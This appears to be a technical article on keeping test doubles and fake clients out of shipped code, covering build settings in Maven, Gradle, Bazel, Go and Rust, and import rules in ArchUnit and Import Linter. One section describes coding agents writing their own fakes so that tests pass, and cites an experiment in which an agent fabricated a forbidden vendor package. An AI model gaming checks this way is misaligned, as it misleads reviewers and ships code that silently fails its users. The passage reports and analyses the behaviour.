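# Keeping test doubles and fake clients out of production code

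## What test doubles are and how they end up in shipped code

A test double is an object that stands in for a real component of a program during a test. Programmers write doubles because real components are often awkward to test against. A payment provider moves money, a mail server sends mail, and a database takes seconds to fill and empty again. Doubles belong in test code, and software teams use build settings and automated checks on code structure to keep them there. Occasionally one still gets into the shipped program, which then saves records to a fake database or sends payments to a fake provider.

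Test doubles are named after stunt doubles in film. In *Test Double Patterns*, the testing consultant Gerard Meszaros (2007) explains that a stunt double has to resemble the actor only as closely as the scene requires. A test double likewise has to offer the same operations as the real component, but only the ones the test needs. Meszaros says the usual reasons for using one are that the real component is unavailable, won't return the results the test needs, or has unwanted side effects. Doubles can also make tests faster. He describes a project whose tests ran 50 times faster after it replaced its database with in-memory tables.

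### A checkout and its doubles

Take an online shop. Its checkout module receives a basket, charges the customer and marks the order as paid. The checkout code does not contact the payment company itself. It calls `PaymentGateway`, an interface, meaning a list of operations with no code behind them, and any class that supplies those operations can do the work. The shop has two such classes. `ProviderClient` sends each charge over the network to the payment provider, using a secret key, and returns the provider's answer. `ApprovingGateway` lives in the test package and approves every charge:

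```java
package shop.testing;

public class ApprovingGateway implements PaymentGateway {
    private final Map<String, Money> charges = new HashMap<>();

    public Receipt charge(Card card, Money amount) {
        String id = "tx-" + (charges.size() + 1);
        charges.put(id, amount);
        return Receipt.approved(id);
    }
}
```

Meszaros sorts doubles into five kinds by how tests use them, and tests of the checkout can use all five. A dummy only fills a required parameter. A test of the "your basket is empty" message has to pass the checkout some gateway, but no charge will happen, so an empty object will do. A stub returns a chosen answer, such as "card declined", so that a test can confirm that the order stays unpaid. A spy records the calls it receives, so that the test can check afterwards whether the checkout charged the card once or twice. A test sets up a mock in advance with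 the calls it should receive (one charge, of 40 euros), and the mock fails the test if the actual calls differ.

The fifth kind, the fake, is a working but simplified implementation, such as an in-memory database. The Clean Code Blog (2014) gives a smaller example, a login check that accepts anyone whose username is "Bob". `ApprovingGateway` is a fake too, although the border is blurry, since a gateway that can only return "approved" looks a lot like a stub. Meszaros counts small hard-coded replacements for web services as fakes.

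Other writers define these terms differently. Meszaros's *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies* (2003–2008) compares the terms used in nine sources and finds that they conflict. One Java testing book, for instance, uses "dummy object" for what Meszaros calls a fake. In everyday speech, "mock" can mean nearly any test double. A class called `MockGateway` may therefore be any of the five kinds, and its name is weak evidence of what it does.

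Fakes are the main concern in shipped code. A test has to load a stub with answers and a mock with expectations, but it only has to install a fake, so a fake can also run without a test. *XUnit patterns* (Batchelder, 2007) quotes the programmer Martin Fowler's definition, which says that fakes work but "take some shortcut which makes them not suitable for production". The shortcut in `ApprovingGateway` is that it doesn't move any money.

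Tests also need a fixture, which is the fixed data or state that a test prepares before it starts. In the tutorial *xUnit Test Patterns and Smells*, Meszaros (2009) tests an invoice by first creating two addresses, a customer with a 30 percent discount, a product priced at 19.99 and a blank invoice. For the checkout, the fixture could be a basket with two items and a made-up card number. Fixtures can also end up in a shipped program, for example as an order history that shows every customer the same three invented orders.

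### How the parts connect

A production module is a unit of source code that the build puts into the shipped program. A test-only package is one that only tests may depend on. When code in one file uses a class from another, usually through an `import` line at the top, programmers represent this as an arrow from the first file to the second, called an import edge. Together, these edges form the dependency graph. A tool can read the graph from the source or compiled files without running anything, so it is easy to check.

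The checkout never creates its own gateway. It receives one from outside, an arrangement called dependency injection. In the short definition that Meszaros (2007), in *xUnit Test Patterns*, gives, the calling code provides the object that the code under test depends on. Some part of the program must still decide which gateway to provide, and that part is the composition root, the place where a program creates its concrete implementations and connects them to the code that uses them. In the shop it is a class called `Main`:

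```java
PaymentGateway gateway = new ProviderClient(System.getenv("PAYMENT_KEY"));
Checkout checkout = new Checkout(gateway);
```

A test does the same with `new ApprovingGateway()` in the first line. The compiler accepts either version, and `Checkout` runs the same code with both. Dependency injection exists partly to make this swap easy, but it makes the swap equally easy in production, where one line in `Main` determines whether the shop takes money.

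In a healthy version of the shop, `Main` has edges to `Checkout` and `ProviderClient`, which both have edges to `PaymentGateway`. The tests have edges to `Checkout` and `ApprovingGateway`. Several edges run from test code to production code, but none run the other way.

### Two routes into the shipped program

Suppose a developer wants to click through the shop on a laptop and has no payment key. She imports `shop.testing.ApprovingGateway` into `Main`, replaces the first line, tries out her page and forgets to change the line back. The shipped program now contains an imported double: a test double that lives in test code and that a production module uses. The mistake leaves a clear mark, because the dependency graph has gained an edge from production code to the test-only package. (A build that hides test code from production would have refused to compile the change at all.)

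Another developer with the same problem leaves the test package alone and writes a new class beside the checkout code:

```java
package shop.checkout;

public class LocalGateway implements PaymentGateway {
    public Receipt charge(Card card, Money amount) {
        return Receipt.approved(UUID.randomUUID().toString());
    }
}
```

`Main` then creates a `LocalGateway`. This is an in-module fake, a fake whose source code lies inside a production module. It does the same thing as `ApprovingGateway` but looks different in the graph. The new edge runs from `Main` to the checkout module, where `Main` already had an edge, and no production code uses anything from the test package. The graph loses an edge if the developer also deleted the line that created `ProviderClient`, but not if she kept that line and put the fake behind a condition.

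Teams sometimes ship test doubles deliberately and for good reasons. *Hoisting test code into production* (Holgate, 2004) describes a team whose tests plugged mock data sources in at the top of the application and so exercised 90 percent of what the running system did. The team then moved those mocks into the production code as configurable data sources, and could run the entire application from canned data. A demonstration mode works the same way. A fake in a production module becomes a defect when the live configuration selects it, or when the people running the system do not know it is there.

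### Meszaros's "Test Logic in Production"

Programmers worried about test code in production long before coding agents existed. Meszaros's 2007 book describes a "smell", a visible symptom of a deeper problem in code, called Test Logic in Production. Test Smell Catalog's *Test Logic In Production Code* defines it as shipped code containing logic "that should be exercised only during tests". Meszaros names four causes.

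The most familiar way test doubles end up in shipped code is the test hook, a branch in production code that behaves differently under test. In *Quality Code*, Vance (2013) shows the typical form, a class with a `testing` flag that mocks something up when the flag is true and runs the real code otherwise. He says most code bases contain some version of it, but he gives no count. Meszaros lists hooks both as a smell and as a pattern for making code testable, and he concedes that in procedural languages without function pointers there is mostly no other way to install a stub.

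"For Tests Only" refers to methods in a production class that only the tests call. Enterprise Craftsmanship's *Code pollution* treats this as part of a wider habit of adding code to the main code base just to make unit testing possible. Equality pollution is a narrower problem that involves the `equals` method. Many mocks call `equals` on the objects involved to compare the arguments they receive with the expected ones, so a programmer may add or change that method to suit a test. The shipped program then contains a definition of equality that only the test needed.

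The remaining cause is the mistake the first developer made. The Test Smell Catalog calls it *Test Dependency In Production*, meaning that production executables depend on test executables.

`LocalGateway` fits the general definition of the smell but none of the four causes very well. The test hook comes closest, but a hook keeps the real code in its other branch, and `LocalGateway` has no such branch. The usual warning about the smell doesn't quite fit either. Test Smell Catalog's *Equality Pollution* calls a system that behaves differently in the test lab and in production "a recipe for disaster". With an unconditional in-module fake, the shop approves every card both in the tests and for real customers, so comparing the two would reveal no difference.

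### Why an agent without access writes its own fake

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands, and that keeps working until its task looks finished. Teams often run agents in a sealed environment with no network and no secrets, which is sensible, since few people would give one a live payment key. But an agent in that environment might be asked to add card payments to the checkout and get the tests to pass. The payment provider's software package may not install. The agent has no key, and any call to the provider times out.

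The agent can stop and report that it cannot finish, write `ProviderClient` from the documentation and say that the code has never been run, or produce something that works immediately. If success is measured by a passing test run, only the third option counts as success. Importing `ApprovingGateway` into production code would also work immediately, but the build may block it, a rule may flag it, and in a young project nobody may have written that class yet. A new five-line class next to the checkout code compiles immediately and avoids these obstacles.

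Using a stub as a placeholder is also accepted practice in ordinary development. Meszaros describes the temporary test stub, an empty shell of a class with hard-coded return values that stands in for a component that does not exist yet. Test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code, often requires such stubs. Programmers replace the stub as soon as the real component becomes available, and the practice is safe only because somebody does this. An agent in a sealed environment never gets the real component, so its session ends with the stub in place. A reviewer then has to replace the stub, but may not know that it needs replacing.

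Matter (2026) observed closely related behavior in the experiments in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, which had agents set up small software projects that needed a package they had no legitimate way to obtain. In one project, the package was available only through the vendor's own channel, as a payment provider's software might be. The agents first tried a normal installation. When that failed, they wrote their own stubs, and the tests passed. One agent, whose instructions explicitly forbade stand-ins, wrote in its log "Since it's not available externally, and the tests need it", then created the vendor's package itself. Matter cautions that such logs record what an agent wrote before acting and do not establish why it acted.

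That agent invented a substitute package and installed it under the real one's name. It did not put a fake inside a production module, which matters for any rule that inspects the project's own source code. The experiment shows that an agent can be pushed to invent a substitute when a dependency is missing, tests must pass, and it can write whatever is missing. How often the same pressure produces a `LocalGateway` is a separate empirical question.

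### What goes wrong when a fake ships

Suppose `LocalGateway` goes live. A customer enters a card number and the gateway returns "approved" with a random transaction number. The checkout marks the order as paid, the warehouse sends the goods, and the customer gets a receipt. No log contains an error. The shop discovers the missing payments when somebody compares the month's orders with the bank statement.

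If a shop ships `ProviderClient` but forgets the key, the first charge fails, customers complain, and a developer probably fixes it the same day. A fake is harder to notice because it returns plausible values of the right type, and every later part of the program treats them as true. The login check that admits Bob is even more dangerous than a fake payment client, because it works well in a test but would let anyone into a live system.

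Passing tests are weak evidence that no fake has shipped. Meszaros advises teams to keep at least one test that runs without any double, because tests with doubles exercise a configuration that production will not use. The advice is good, but a test that starts the whole shop through `Main` and checks for a paid order will pass with `LocalGateway` in place. To catch the fake, a test has to check something outside the program, such as whether the charge appears in a trial account on the provider's side, and an agent without network access cannot run such a test.

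The remaining rules check where code lives and which code uses which, without needing a network or a running program. Teams adopted them to stop production code from importing test doubles from the test package. A fake defined inside a production module does the same damage to the shop without reaching into the test package, so these rules may miss it.

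## Build settings that hide test code from production

A build tool turns source files into the program that a team ships by finding the libraries the code needs, running the compiler and packaging the result. The compiler can only use the classes that the build tool points it to, so the tool can leave out the test package when it compiles production code. A developer who imports `ApprovingGateway` into the shop's `Main` then gets an error on her laptop within seconds.

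Many build tools do something like this by default, but they differ in when the error appears and how easily someone can switch off the protection without noticing.

### Maven and Gradle

The standard layout for Maven, a widely used build tool for Java, puts application code in `src/main/java` and test code in `src/test/java`, as described in Apache Maven's *Introduction to the Standard Directory Layout*. Apache Maven's *Introduction to the Build Lifecycle* lists the fixed order of build phases. Maven compiles the main directory, compiles the test directory, runs the tests and then packs the main classes into a JAR, the archive file in which Java programs ship.

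During the first of these phases, the test directory is not on the classpath, the list of places where the compiler looks for classes. If `Main` imports `shop.testing.ApprovingGateway`, the compiler reports that the package does not exist, and the build stops before any tests run. Test code can still import the main classes, because they are on the classpath when Maven compiles the tests.

Maven treats outside libraries in a similar way. Every library that a project uses has a scope, which determines the classpaths it joins. Mockito, a popular Java library for creating mocks, should have the scope `test`:

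```xml
<dependency>
  <groupId>org.mockito</groupId>
  <artifactId>mockito-core</artifactId>
  <version>${mockito.version}</version>
  <scope>test</scope>
</dependency>
```

According to Apache Maven's *Introduction to the Dependency Mechanism*, a library with this scope is available only for compiling and running tests. Production code that imports Mockito therefore fails in the same phase as production code that imports `ApprovingGateway`. The scope is also not transitive, so a project that uses the shop as a library does not inherit the shop's copy of Mockito.

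Gradle, the other common build tool for Java, borrows Maven's directory layout. In Gradle, a source set is a group of files with its own classpath. Gradle's documentation describes one compilation task for the `main` source set, another for `test`, and a packaging task that takes only the main classes. Developers declare a library under `implementation` if production code needs it and under `testImplementation` if only the tests do. But a source set's files come from a list of directories, and a team can add any directory to the list for `main` with one line in the build file, including `src/test/java`, which would remove the boundary between test and production code.

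### Go, Rust, JavaScript and Python

Go separates test code by file name. `go build` skips every file whose name ends in `_test.go`, and `go test` includes them. If a production file uses a fake from `gateway_test.go`, `go build` fails with an undefined-name error. The tests may still pass, because `go test` compiles a package's test files together with its production files. Someone who runs only the tests, as a coding agent might, can therefore miss that the code does not build.

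In Rust, a programmer writes `#[cfg(test)]` above a piece of code, and the compiler drops that code unless it is building tests. Rust projects also list some libraries as `dev-dependencies`, which only tests, examples and benchmarks can use. If ordinary code uses either, the normal build fails.

JavaScript and Python projects usually have a list of development dependencies too, but it only controls what gets installed. On a developer's laptop, npm (the standard JavaScript package manager) installs both ordinary and development packages, and a production file can import from either group. If the team leaves the development packages off the live server, the program crashes there when it reaches the import, and that may be the first sign of the mistake. The program won't crash this way if the team uses a bundler, a tool that copies all imported code into one file before deployment. The bundler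 runs on a machine that has the development packages, so it copies any mocking library the code imports into the shipped file without reporting a problem.

Python programs fail in the same way, when the import line runs and the package is missing. The standard mocking module, `unittest.mock`, is always available because it comes with Python. The list of development dependencies also doesn't affect fakes in the project's own `tests` folder, because that folder isn't installed as a separate package.

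### A Bazel build that stops

Bazel is an open-source build tool from Google for very large code bases in many languages. Developers describe their code in `BUILD` files as a set of targets, such as libraries, programs and tests. Bazel's *Common definitions* explains the settings that targets share. `srcs` lists the files that go into a target, and `deps` lists the other targets whose code it uses. Developers therefore write down the dependency graph in advance, and Bazel can check it without reading any Java.

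The most important setting here is `testonly`. If a target has it, only other `testonly` targets may depend on it. Tests have it automatically. According to the documentation, the setting is meant to keep the target out of programs released to production.

The shop's test package could look like this in Bazel:

```python
# shop/testing/BUILD.bazel
java_library(
    name = "approving_gateway",
    testonly = True,
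    srcs = ["ApprovingGateway.java"],
    deps = ["//shop/payment:api"],
    visibility = ["//visibility:public"],
)
```

The target `//shop/payment:api` contains the `PaymentGateway` interface. Now suppose a developer changes `Checkout` so that it falls back on `ApprovingGateway` when nobody supplies a gateway. She adds the import to `Checkout.java`, and the compiler cannot find the class, because `checkout` does not list the fake as a dependency. So she lists it:

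```python
# shop/checkout/BUILD.bazel
java_library(
    name = "checkout",
    srcs = ["Checkout.java"],
    deps = [
        "//shop/payment:api",
        "//shop/testing:approving_gateway",
    ],
)
```

The build now stops even earlier, with an error like this:

```
ERROR: in java_library rule //shop/checkout:checkout:
non-test target '//shop/checkout:checkout' depends on
testonly target '//shop/testing:approving_gateway'
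and doesn't have testonly attribute set
```

VirtusLab's *1.2.4 testonly Attribute*, a lesson in a Bazel tutorial, reproduces the same failure with a small server and a library of test helpers. Bazel reports the failure during analysis, when it works out what to build, before running a compiler. The error message identifies the target that declared the dependency, here `checkout`, because that is where someone has to remove it.

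The fake in this example is deliberately public. Bazel has a separate setting, `visibility`, which controls which packages may depend on a target. By default, a target is private to its own package. The two settings apply independently, so VirtusLab's example fails even though the helper library is open to everyone. Opening the fake only to packages that contain tests would not always keep it out of production code, because `visibility` applies to whole packages. If the checkout and its tests are in the same package, both could use the fake, whereas `testonly` allows the tests to use it and blocks the checkout.

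Other tools use the same idea. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has an equivalent rule in its build. Chromium's *Propagate test-only flag to build_script targets* fixes a case where the rule blocked a legitimate build because an automatically generated target lacked the test-only mark. Bazel did not always enforce `testonly`. *Correctly set testonly to test targets* (2016) corrected the marks in RE2, a Google text-search library, because the next version of Bazel would start checking them.

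### The same fake in the checkout's own files

The developer still wants her fallback. She copies `ApprovingGateway.java` into the checkout directory, changes its first line from `package shop.testing` to `package shop.checkout`, and edits the `BUILD` file again:

```python
# shop/checkout/BUILD.bazel
java_library(
    name = "checkout",
    srcs = [
        "ApprovingGateway.java",
        "Checkout.java",
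    ],
    deps = ["//shop/payment:api"],
)
```

A fake listed in the `srcs` of `checkout` builds without an error or a warning, even though `checkout` is production code. The `testonly` check compares two targets joined by a dependency, and here the file is part of a single target. The fake needs `PaymentGateway`, but every real gateway does too, so that dependency doesn't identify it as test code.

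She may not even have to edit the `BUILD` file. Many teams write `srcs = glob(["*.java"])`, which picks up every Java file in the directory. If her team does, she only has to add a new file, and a reviewer looking for dependency changes will find none.

No value of `testonly` helps here. Marking `checkout` would keep both the fake and the checkout itself out of the released program. The team could move the fake into its own target and mark that one, and Bazel would then reject the dependency as before. But somebody would first have to notice that the class is a fake, and by then it would be easier to delete it.

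The other tools work the same way. Maven compiles whatever is in `src/main/java`. Go builds `approving_gateway.go` because its name doesn't end in `_test.go`, and Rust compiles any module in the program that isn't marked `#[cfg(test)]`. All these settings depend on where the author put the code or how she labeled it, so they treat a fake written into production code as production code.

### Fakes that several teams share

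Hiding test code from production can also hide it from other teams' tests. Suppose the refunds team needs a gateway that approves everything. If `ApprovingGateway` is in the checkout project's `src/test/java`, Maven leaves it out of the JAR that the refunds team uses. A Go package cannot import another package's `_test.go` files, and Rust enables `cfg(test)` only for the package under test.

The refunds team could write its own fake, but two fakes of the same provider tend to become inconsistent over time. Moving the fake into the production source set is more tempting because every test can reach it there, but all production code can reach it too, and the fake ships in every release. *Boosting test reusability with test fixtures*, by mbt925, explains that before the Android build plugin properly supported shared fixtures, developers either created a separate module or put the fixtures in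 the main source set.

The separate module is the better choice. A test-only package gives the fake a place that all tests can reach, and it turns each use of the fake into a dependency that a build tool can check. The tools offer different versions of it, and they differ in who has to get the setting right:

| Tool | Where a shared fake can live | What keeps production code away from it |
|---|---|---|
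| Maven | an additional test JAR or a separate project | each project that uses it must set the scope to `test` |
| Gradle | a `testFixtures` source set | each project that uses it must declare it under `testImplementation` |
| Bazel | a separate target | the `testonly` mark on the fake |
| Go | an ordinary package | nothing in the standard build |
| Rust | code behind an optional feature | each project that uses it must enable the feature for tests only |
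| JavaScript, Python | an ordinary package | at most, its absence from the live server |

In Gradle, the `java-test-fixtures` plugin creates the extra source set, called `testFixtures`. Gradle's documentation uses "fixtures" loosely, for any code that helps with testing, so fakes can go there too. Code in `testFixtures` can use the production classes, and tests can use the fixtures. Another project's tests can get them with `testImplementation(testFixtures(project(":payment")))`. If a developer writes `implementation` instead of `testImplementation`, Gradle adds the fakes to the production classpath without reporting a problem. Gradle also publishes the fixtures alongside the library unless the team turns this off.

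Maven's version depends even more on the people who use it. Apache Maven's *How to create a jar containing test classes* describes two methods. The easy one packs the test directory into an additional JAR, but projects that use this JAR have to add the libraries it needs by hand. The preferred one moves the shared test code to a separate project, puts the fakes in `src/main/java`, and removes the `test` scope from JUnit, the standard Java test library. Maven then treats that project as an ordinary library.

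Each project that uses the fakes then needs the line `<scope>test</scope>`, which makes them and the libraries they bring along available only to tests. Without that line, Maven applies its default scope, `compile`, which adds a library to every classpath and passes it on to any project that depends on this one. Apache Maven's *Maven Dependencies* notes that developers often leave the scope out, and its own example of a test JAR, `reusable-test-support`, has no scope.

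Bazel instead marks the fake itself. The owner of `approving_gateway` sets `testonly` once, and any team that tries to use it in production gets a build error. For a fake that many teams share, this is safer than relying on each team to remember to set a scope.

### How the separation lapses

Bazel's documentation recommends using `testonly` sparingly, because everything that depends on marked code must be marked too. An integration test, for example, may start the same server program that the team releases, with a fake gateway inside. That program cannot contain a `testonly` target, so the documentation suggests that such fakes "should probably not be marked testonly". It reserves the mark for code that is dangerous even to include, for instance because it always overrides normal behavior. By that standard `ApprovingGateway` might go unmarked, since it does nothing until `Main` selects it.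 A team can avoid the problem by building a second server for its tests, with its own composition root and `testonly` mark, but then it no longer tests exactly the program it ships.

A team can mark all the targets in a `BUILD` file as test-only by writing `package(default_testonly = True)` at the top, but VirtusLab's *0.2.6 package() Function* points out that a single target can override this default with `testonly = False`. It is just as easy to mark a production target as test-only. When the build fails because `checkout` "doesn't have testonly attribute set", a developer or an agent in a hurry may read the message as an instruction and set the attribute. The error then moves to the next target that depends on `checkout`, and from there up to the server. If someone marks the server as well, the build succeeds, and Bazel can't detect that a script later copies this "test" program to the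 live machines.

An alias can make an unprotected fake look protected. In Bazel, an alias is a second name for an existing target, and it accepts a `testonly` setting that has no effect. Bazel's *General Rules* states that only the setting on the original target counts. The commit that added this warning, Bazel's *Explicitly mention that `alias()` ignores `testonly`*, explains how the mistake comes about. A team has a fake authentication library, which lets people in without a real check. The fake is not marked `testonly`, but its `visibility` admits only a few trusted users. The team then wants to offer it to everyone's tests, so it creates a public alias:

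```python
alias(
    name = "fake_auth_for_tests",
    actual = "//auth/internal:fake_auth",
    testonly = True,  # Bazel ignores this line
    visibility = ["//visibility:public"],
)
```

Any production program can then use the fake through the alias, although someone reading the file would think it couldn't. According to the commit, this misuse is hard to detect. A build file in Android's source code has a similar alias, which gives GoogleTest, a C++ test library, a second name and sets `testonly = 1`. Bazel ignores the setting there too. This does much less harm than exposing a fake login check, because a test library that ships by accident mostly wastes space.

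Even experienced developers can be unsure which targets a test-only mark covers. Takahashi (2025), in *testonly in the top-level*, asked the developers of GN, the build tool that Chromium uses, whether one `testonly = true` at the top of a file marks every target in it as test-only. According to a comment in the code, it did, but the reference guide did not mention this. The reply called the way such settings spread "a bit subtle".

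In Bazel, a `testonly` target may run a script that produces a file, such as a list of invented orders for a fixture. VirtusLab found that Bazel 9 lets a production target include that file by default, although it rejects a dependency on the target itself. Bazel 10 checks which target produced the file and stops the build if that target is `testonly`. Bazel's *Release 10.0.0-pre.20260308.2 (2026-03-16)* (2026) lists the stricter check as an incompatible change, and teams that upgrade can still turn it off.

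In Maven projects, the most common mistake is probably a missing scope on a mocking library. If the shop declares Mockito without `<scope>test</scope>`, Mockito becomes one of its production libraries, and production code can import it. `Main` could then create a gateway that approves every charge with two lines of code, without any class called `ApprovingGateway`. An import rule can at least find this import in the source code. A packaging or deployment mistake may also ship the test package to customers, even if no production code uses it.

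### Checking that a directory stays test-only

Since a mark can go missing, a team may want to check the marks as well. *Preventing production code depending on experiments*, an article from Aspect, a company that works on Bazel, describes a way to do this in Bazel. Alex Eagle, who wrote it, had worked at Google, which kept a folder of experimental code beside its production code. He wanted to let people experiment there without any risk that a production service would depend on the results, so he gave every package in the folder `default_testonly = True`, although the experiments were not tests.

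Eagle saw two weaknesses in this. Individual targets can override the default, and somebody who adds a new package may not know that it needs the setting. So he added a query that runs automatically on every change. For the shop's test package it would be:

```bash
bazel query 'attr(testonly, 0, //shop/testing/...)'
```

The last part selects every target in the directory and its subdirectories. The `attr` function keeps only those whose `testonly` setting is 0, meaning false. If every target is marked `testonly`, the query prints nothing. Otherwise, it prints the names of the targets that production code could use, and the automatic check fails. The query needs only the `BUILD` files and compiles nothing, so it takes little compute.

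Eagle also suggests printing a repair command with the failure. It uses buildozer, a program that edits `BUILD` files, to set the default again in every package:

```bash
buildozer 'set default_testonly True' //shop/testing/...:__pkg__
```

This fixes a package that never had the default, but it leaves any `testonly = False` on an individual target, which somebody has to delete by hand. The query probably also misses the alias problem, because it reads the setting on the alias and not on the target the alias points to.

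The query also checks only the directories that the team names. It can confirm that everything in `shop/testing` is closed to production, but it misses the copy of `ApprovingGateway` in `shop/checkout`. Running it on `shop/checkout` would not help, because it would just list `checkout` as a target without the `testonly` mark, and production targets should not have that mark.

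## Import rules and architecture tests

Build settings protect production code only if someone has declared them correctly. An import rule checks the code itself and fails if one part of the program uses another part that the team has put off limits. Many teams write such rules as architecture tests, which are automated tests that run alongside the ordinary ones but check the code's structure, such as which packages use which, rather than its output.

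An import rule adds little if the build already rejects the import. ArchUnit's developers, who make a free library for architecture tests in Java, acknowledge this about the Java Platform Module System, which lets a Java module hide its packages from other modules. They see no need for a team to replace a working module system with ArchUnit, because the module system checks code at compile time, while ArchUnit checks it only when the tests run.

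Import rules are more useful where the build lets production code use a test double. This is the case in Python and JavaScript, for shared fakes in Go or Maven, and for mocking libraries that a Java project declares without the `test` scope. Each use creates an import that a tool can find.

### From code to graph

A checker first lists the units it will compare, which may be classes, files or modules. It then goes through each unit, collects the references to other units and records them as import edges. For the version of the shop in which a developer left `ApprovingGateway` in `Main`, the most important edges are:

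```
shop.Main                      ->  shop.checkout.Checkout
shop.Main                      ->  shop.testing.ApprovingGateway
shop.checkout.Checkout         ->  shop.payment.PaymentGateway
shop.testing.ApprovingGateway  ->  shop.payment.PaymentGateway
```

A rule is a statement about sets of these units. Let P be the production classes and T the test-only classes. A forbidden-dependency rule fails if the graph contains an edge from a class in P to a class in T, like the one here from `Main` to `ApprovingGateway`. A required-dependency rule fails if an expected edge is missing, such as the one from `Main` to `ProviderClient`.

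Checking direct edges is enough as long as P covers all the production code. If `Checkout` uses a helper class that uses `ApprovingGateway`, the helper also belongs to P, and its edge to `ApprovingGateway` breaks the rule. But if a team sets P to the checkout package alone and the helper is in another package, the tool has to follow chains of edges to detect the dependency.

Some checkers parse source files, some read compiled files, and some run inside the compiler, which occasionally changes the result. For example, the Java compiler drops unused imports and copies the value of a constant into the class that uses it. If a production class uses a constant from a test fixture, such as a made-up card number, its source imports the fixture but its compiled form shows no dependency on it.

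### Writing the rule in ArchUnit

ArchUnit, last released in April 2026, reads bytecode, the compiled instructions in Java's class files. Its importer creates an object for each class file that lists the class's fields, methods, superclasses and calls to other classes. ArchUnit can find what `Main` uses from the bytecode of `Main` alone, but to find which classes use `ApprovingGateway`, it must first build a graph of the dependencies among all the imported classes.

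When an imported class refers to a class outside the import, ArchUnit searches the classpath for it. If the search fails, ArchUnit creates a placeholder that has the right name but may lack details such as superclasses and annotations. A rule about package names still works with a placeholder, but a rule about which classes implement an interface may not.

Most rules have the form "classes that [predicate] should [condition]". The predicate selects the classes to check, and the condition states what must hold for each of them. With `noClasses()` at the start, the condition states what none of them may do. This is a complete test class for the shop:

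```java
package shop;

import com.tngtech.archunit.core.importer.ImportOption;
import com.tngtech.archunit.junit.AnalyzeClasses;
import com.tngtech.archunit.junit.ArchTest;
import com.tngtech.archunit.lang.ArchRule;

import static com.tngtech.archunit.lang.syntax.ArchRuleDefinition.noClasses;

@AnalyzeClasses(
    packages = "shop",
    importOptions = ImportOption.DoNotIncludeTests.class)
class ProductionCodeTest {

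    @ArchTest
    static final ArchRule no_test_doubles =
        noClasses()
            .that().resideOutsideOfPackage("shop.testing..")
            .should().dependOnClassesThat().resideInAnyPackage(
                "shop.testing..", "org.mockito..", "org.easymock..")
            .because("test doubles must not run in the live shop");
}
```

The two dots after a package name stand for any number of subpackages. The `that()` line exempts the test-support package, since its fakes may use each other and Mockito. The exemption matters when `shop.testing` comes from a shared project, because its classes then look like ordinary library code when imported.

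The condition uses `dependOnClassesThat`, while many examples use `accessClassesThat`. An access is a call or the use of a field. A dependency also includes types that a class only mentions, so the rule rejects a production method that takes an `ApprovingGateway` parameter, even if the method never calls it.

If `Main` creates the fake in a method called `createCheckout`, the test fails with a message like this:

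```
Architecture Violation [Priority: MEDIUM] -
Rule 'no classes that reside outside of package 'shop.testing..'
should depend on classes that reside in any package
['shop.testing..', 'org.mockito..', 'org.easymock..'],
because test doubles must not run in the live shop'
was violated (1 times):
Method <shop.Main.createCheckout()> calls constructor
<shop.testing.ApprovingGateway.<init>()> in (Main.java:14)
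```

The report lists every violation with its class and line number. The text after `because` is worth writing carefully, since it may be all that a hurried developer or an agent reads before deciding whether to remove the import or weaken the rule.

### Which classes the rule sees

By convention, a Java test is in the same package as the class it tests. `CheckoutTest` and `Checkout` are both in `shop.checkout`, so a package-name pattern cannot separate them. If the import includes the tests, the rule reports every test that uses `ApprovingGateway`, even though those tests are supposed to use it.

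The only reliable difference between test and production classes is where the compiled files are on disk. ArchUnit's `DoNotIncludeTests` option skips the directories where Maven and Gradle normally put compiled tests, so it may miss tests in a project with an unusual layout. Apache Causeway's *Architecture Test Support*, the manual for a set of ready-made ArchUnit rules, gives a workaround for projects where the option fails, which is to move the architecture tests into a separate Maven module, under `src/main/java`.

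A team can also write its own filter. The example in the ArchUnit guide skips every location that contains `/test/`. If the project is in a folder such as `/home/anna/test/shop`, this filter excludes all of the project's classes from the import, because every class file has `/test/` in its path.

Leaving too much out of a rule is harder to notice than including too much, because the rule passes instead of producing false alarms. ArchUnit catches the extreme case, where a rule's predicate selects no classes, by failing the rule by default. In its guide's example, somebody renames the package `old` to `newer`. Without this safeguard, a rule about `old` would keep passing and check nothing. Teams can turn the safeguard off for one rule with `allowEmptyShould(true)`, or for all rules with a line in `archunit.properties`.

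The safeguard covers only the classes that a rule selects, and not the packages it forbids. If the team renames `shop.testing` to `shop.testkit`, the predicate still selects hundreds of production classes. None of them depends on `shop.testing`, which no longer exists, so the test passes whatever `Main` imports. The architecture test is itself test code, so it can refer to the fake directly and build the pattern from it:

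```java
static final String DOUBLES =
    ApprovingGateway.class.getPackageName() + "..";
```

Moving the class now either updates the pattern or stops the test from compiling. Importing a fake into `Main` once is also a sensible way to check that the rule fails.

### Frozen violations

A team that introduces a rule in an old code base may find hundreds or thousands of violations. ArchUnit can freeze such a rule:

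```java
static final ArchRule no_test_doubles =
    FreezingArchRule.freeze(noClasses() /* the rest of the rule */);
```

The first run stores all existing violations in a text file, and later runs report only new ones. The comparison ignores line numbers, so moving code up or down within a file doesn't cause a failure. When someone fixes a violation, the library removes it from the file, so reintroducing it fails the test.

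Freezing a rule works well for gradual clean-ups, such as removing circular dependencies between packages, but poorly for test doubles. If `Main` was already using `ApprovingGateway` when the rule was frozen, the rule keeps passing while the shop collects no money. Probably few enough production classes use a double that someone can look at each one before freezing the rule.

The settings of the frozen list deserve as much attention as the rule. By default, ArchUnit does not create a new list, so a build server that cannot find the old one does not accept every existing violation. Setting `freeze.refreeze=true` removes this protection because it adds all current violations to the list and reports success.

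A file called `archunit_ignore_patterns.txt` is blunter still. Each line is a search pattern, and the library ignores any violation whose message matches it. This line would silence every present and future violation that mentions the shop's composition root, in all rules at once:

```
.*shop\.Main.*
```

Any of these changes makes a failing test pass while the production code stays the same, so reviewers should treat a change to the list or the pattern file as a change to the rule.

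### Python

Python teams can write the same rule as a contract, a block in a configuration file. The contract type in Import Linter's *Forbidden*, part of the manual for a free Python checker, fits the shop:

```ini
[importlinter]
root_package = shop
include_external_packages = True

[importlinter:contract:no-test-doubles]
name = Production code must not use test doubles
type = forbidden
source_modules =
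    shop.main
    shop.checkout
    shop.payment
forbidden_modules =
    shop.testing
    unittest
    pytest
```

The contract covers subpackages and indirect imports, so it fails if `shop.checkout` imports a helper that imports `shop.testing`. The last two lines need the `include_external_packages` setting, because the import graph otherwise contains only the shop's own modules. Import Linter accepts only top-level names for external packages, so the contract has to ban all of `unittest` rather than just `unittest.mock`. Production code rarely needs the rest of `unittest` anyway.

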